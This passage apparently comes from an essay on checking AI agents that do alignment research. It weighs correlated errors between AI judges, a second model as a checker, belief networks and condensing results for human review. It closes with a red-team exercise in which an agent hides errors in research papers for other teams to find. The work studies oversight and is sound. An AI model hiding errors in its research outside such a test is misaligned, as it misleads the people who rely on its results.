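Running the schools' agents on language models from different developers could make their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If the same correlations held for five schools, moving them from one family to five different ones would raise the effective number of independent bets from 1.6 to 2.1.

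*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is less encouraging. Its ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors than judges from different families, but the whole panel was still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges. Different developers may train on much of the same text, which could explain why changing developer helps only partly.

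Using a second model also has a drawback if it is worse at research. In the running example, the 60/25/15 split gave a 51.6% chance of success when s, the constant that sets how quickly returns flatten, was 30. Suppose any language model has a 20% chance of a blind spot that ruins all its work.

| Language models | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All three schools use the same model | 41.3% |
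| B and C use a second, equally good model | 42.3% |
| B and C use a second model that works half as fast | 39.2% |

The gain is only one percentage point because most of the chance of success comes from A. The second model has to work at least about four fifths as fast as the first to be worth using. But this calculation counts a ruined project only as a failure. A blind spot could also make a failed method look successful, and a developer might then deploy it.

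For that reason, a second model may be more useful as a checker than as a researcher. It could read the logs, repeat the most important experiments and look for errors in all three schools' work, while the schools keep the strongest model for their own research. The measured correlations suggest it would still miss many of the same errors, so people should check a sample too.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering rather than using different base models. The networks are diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. A laboratory could use one to show which of A's, B's and C's results rest on the same assumption. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results that capture most of its findings, leaving human reviewers less to check and fewer dependencies to trace. The developers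 could score a condensed version by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from it. But if both agents share a blind spot, the condensed version could reproduce it and still score highly.

They also propose rehearsing the failure by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. If the laboratory ran this exercise on all three schools, planting the same errors in each school's work, it would learn which errors it can expose by changing the school, reviewer or language model.
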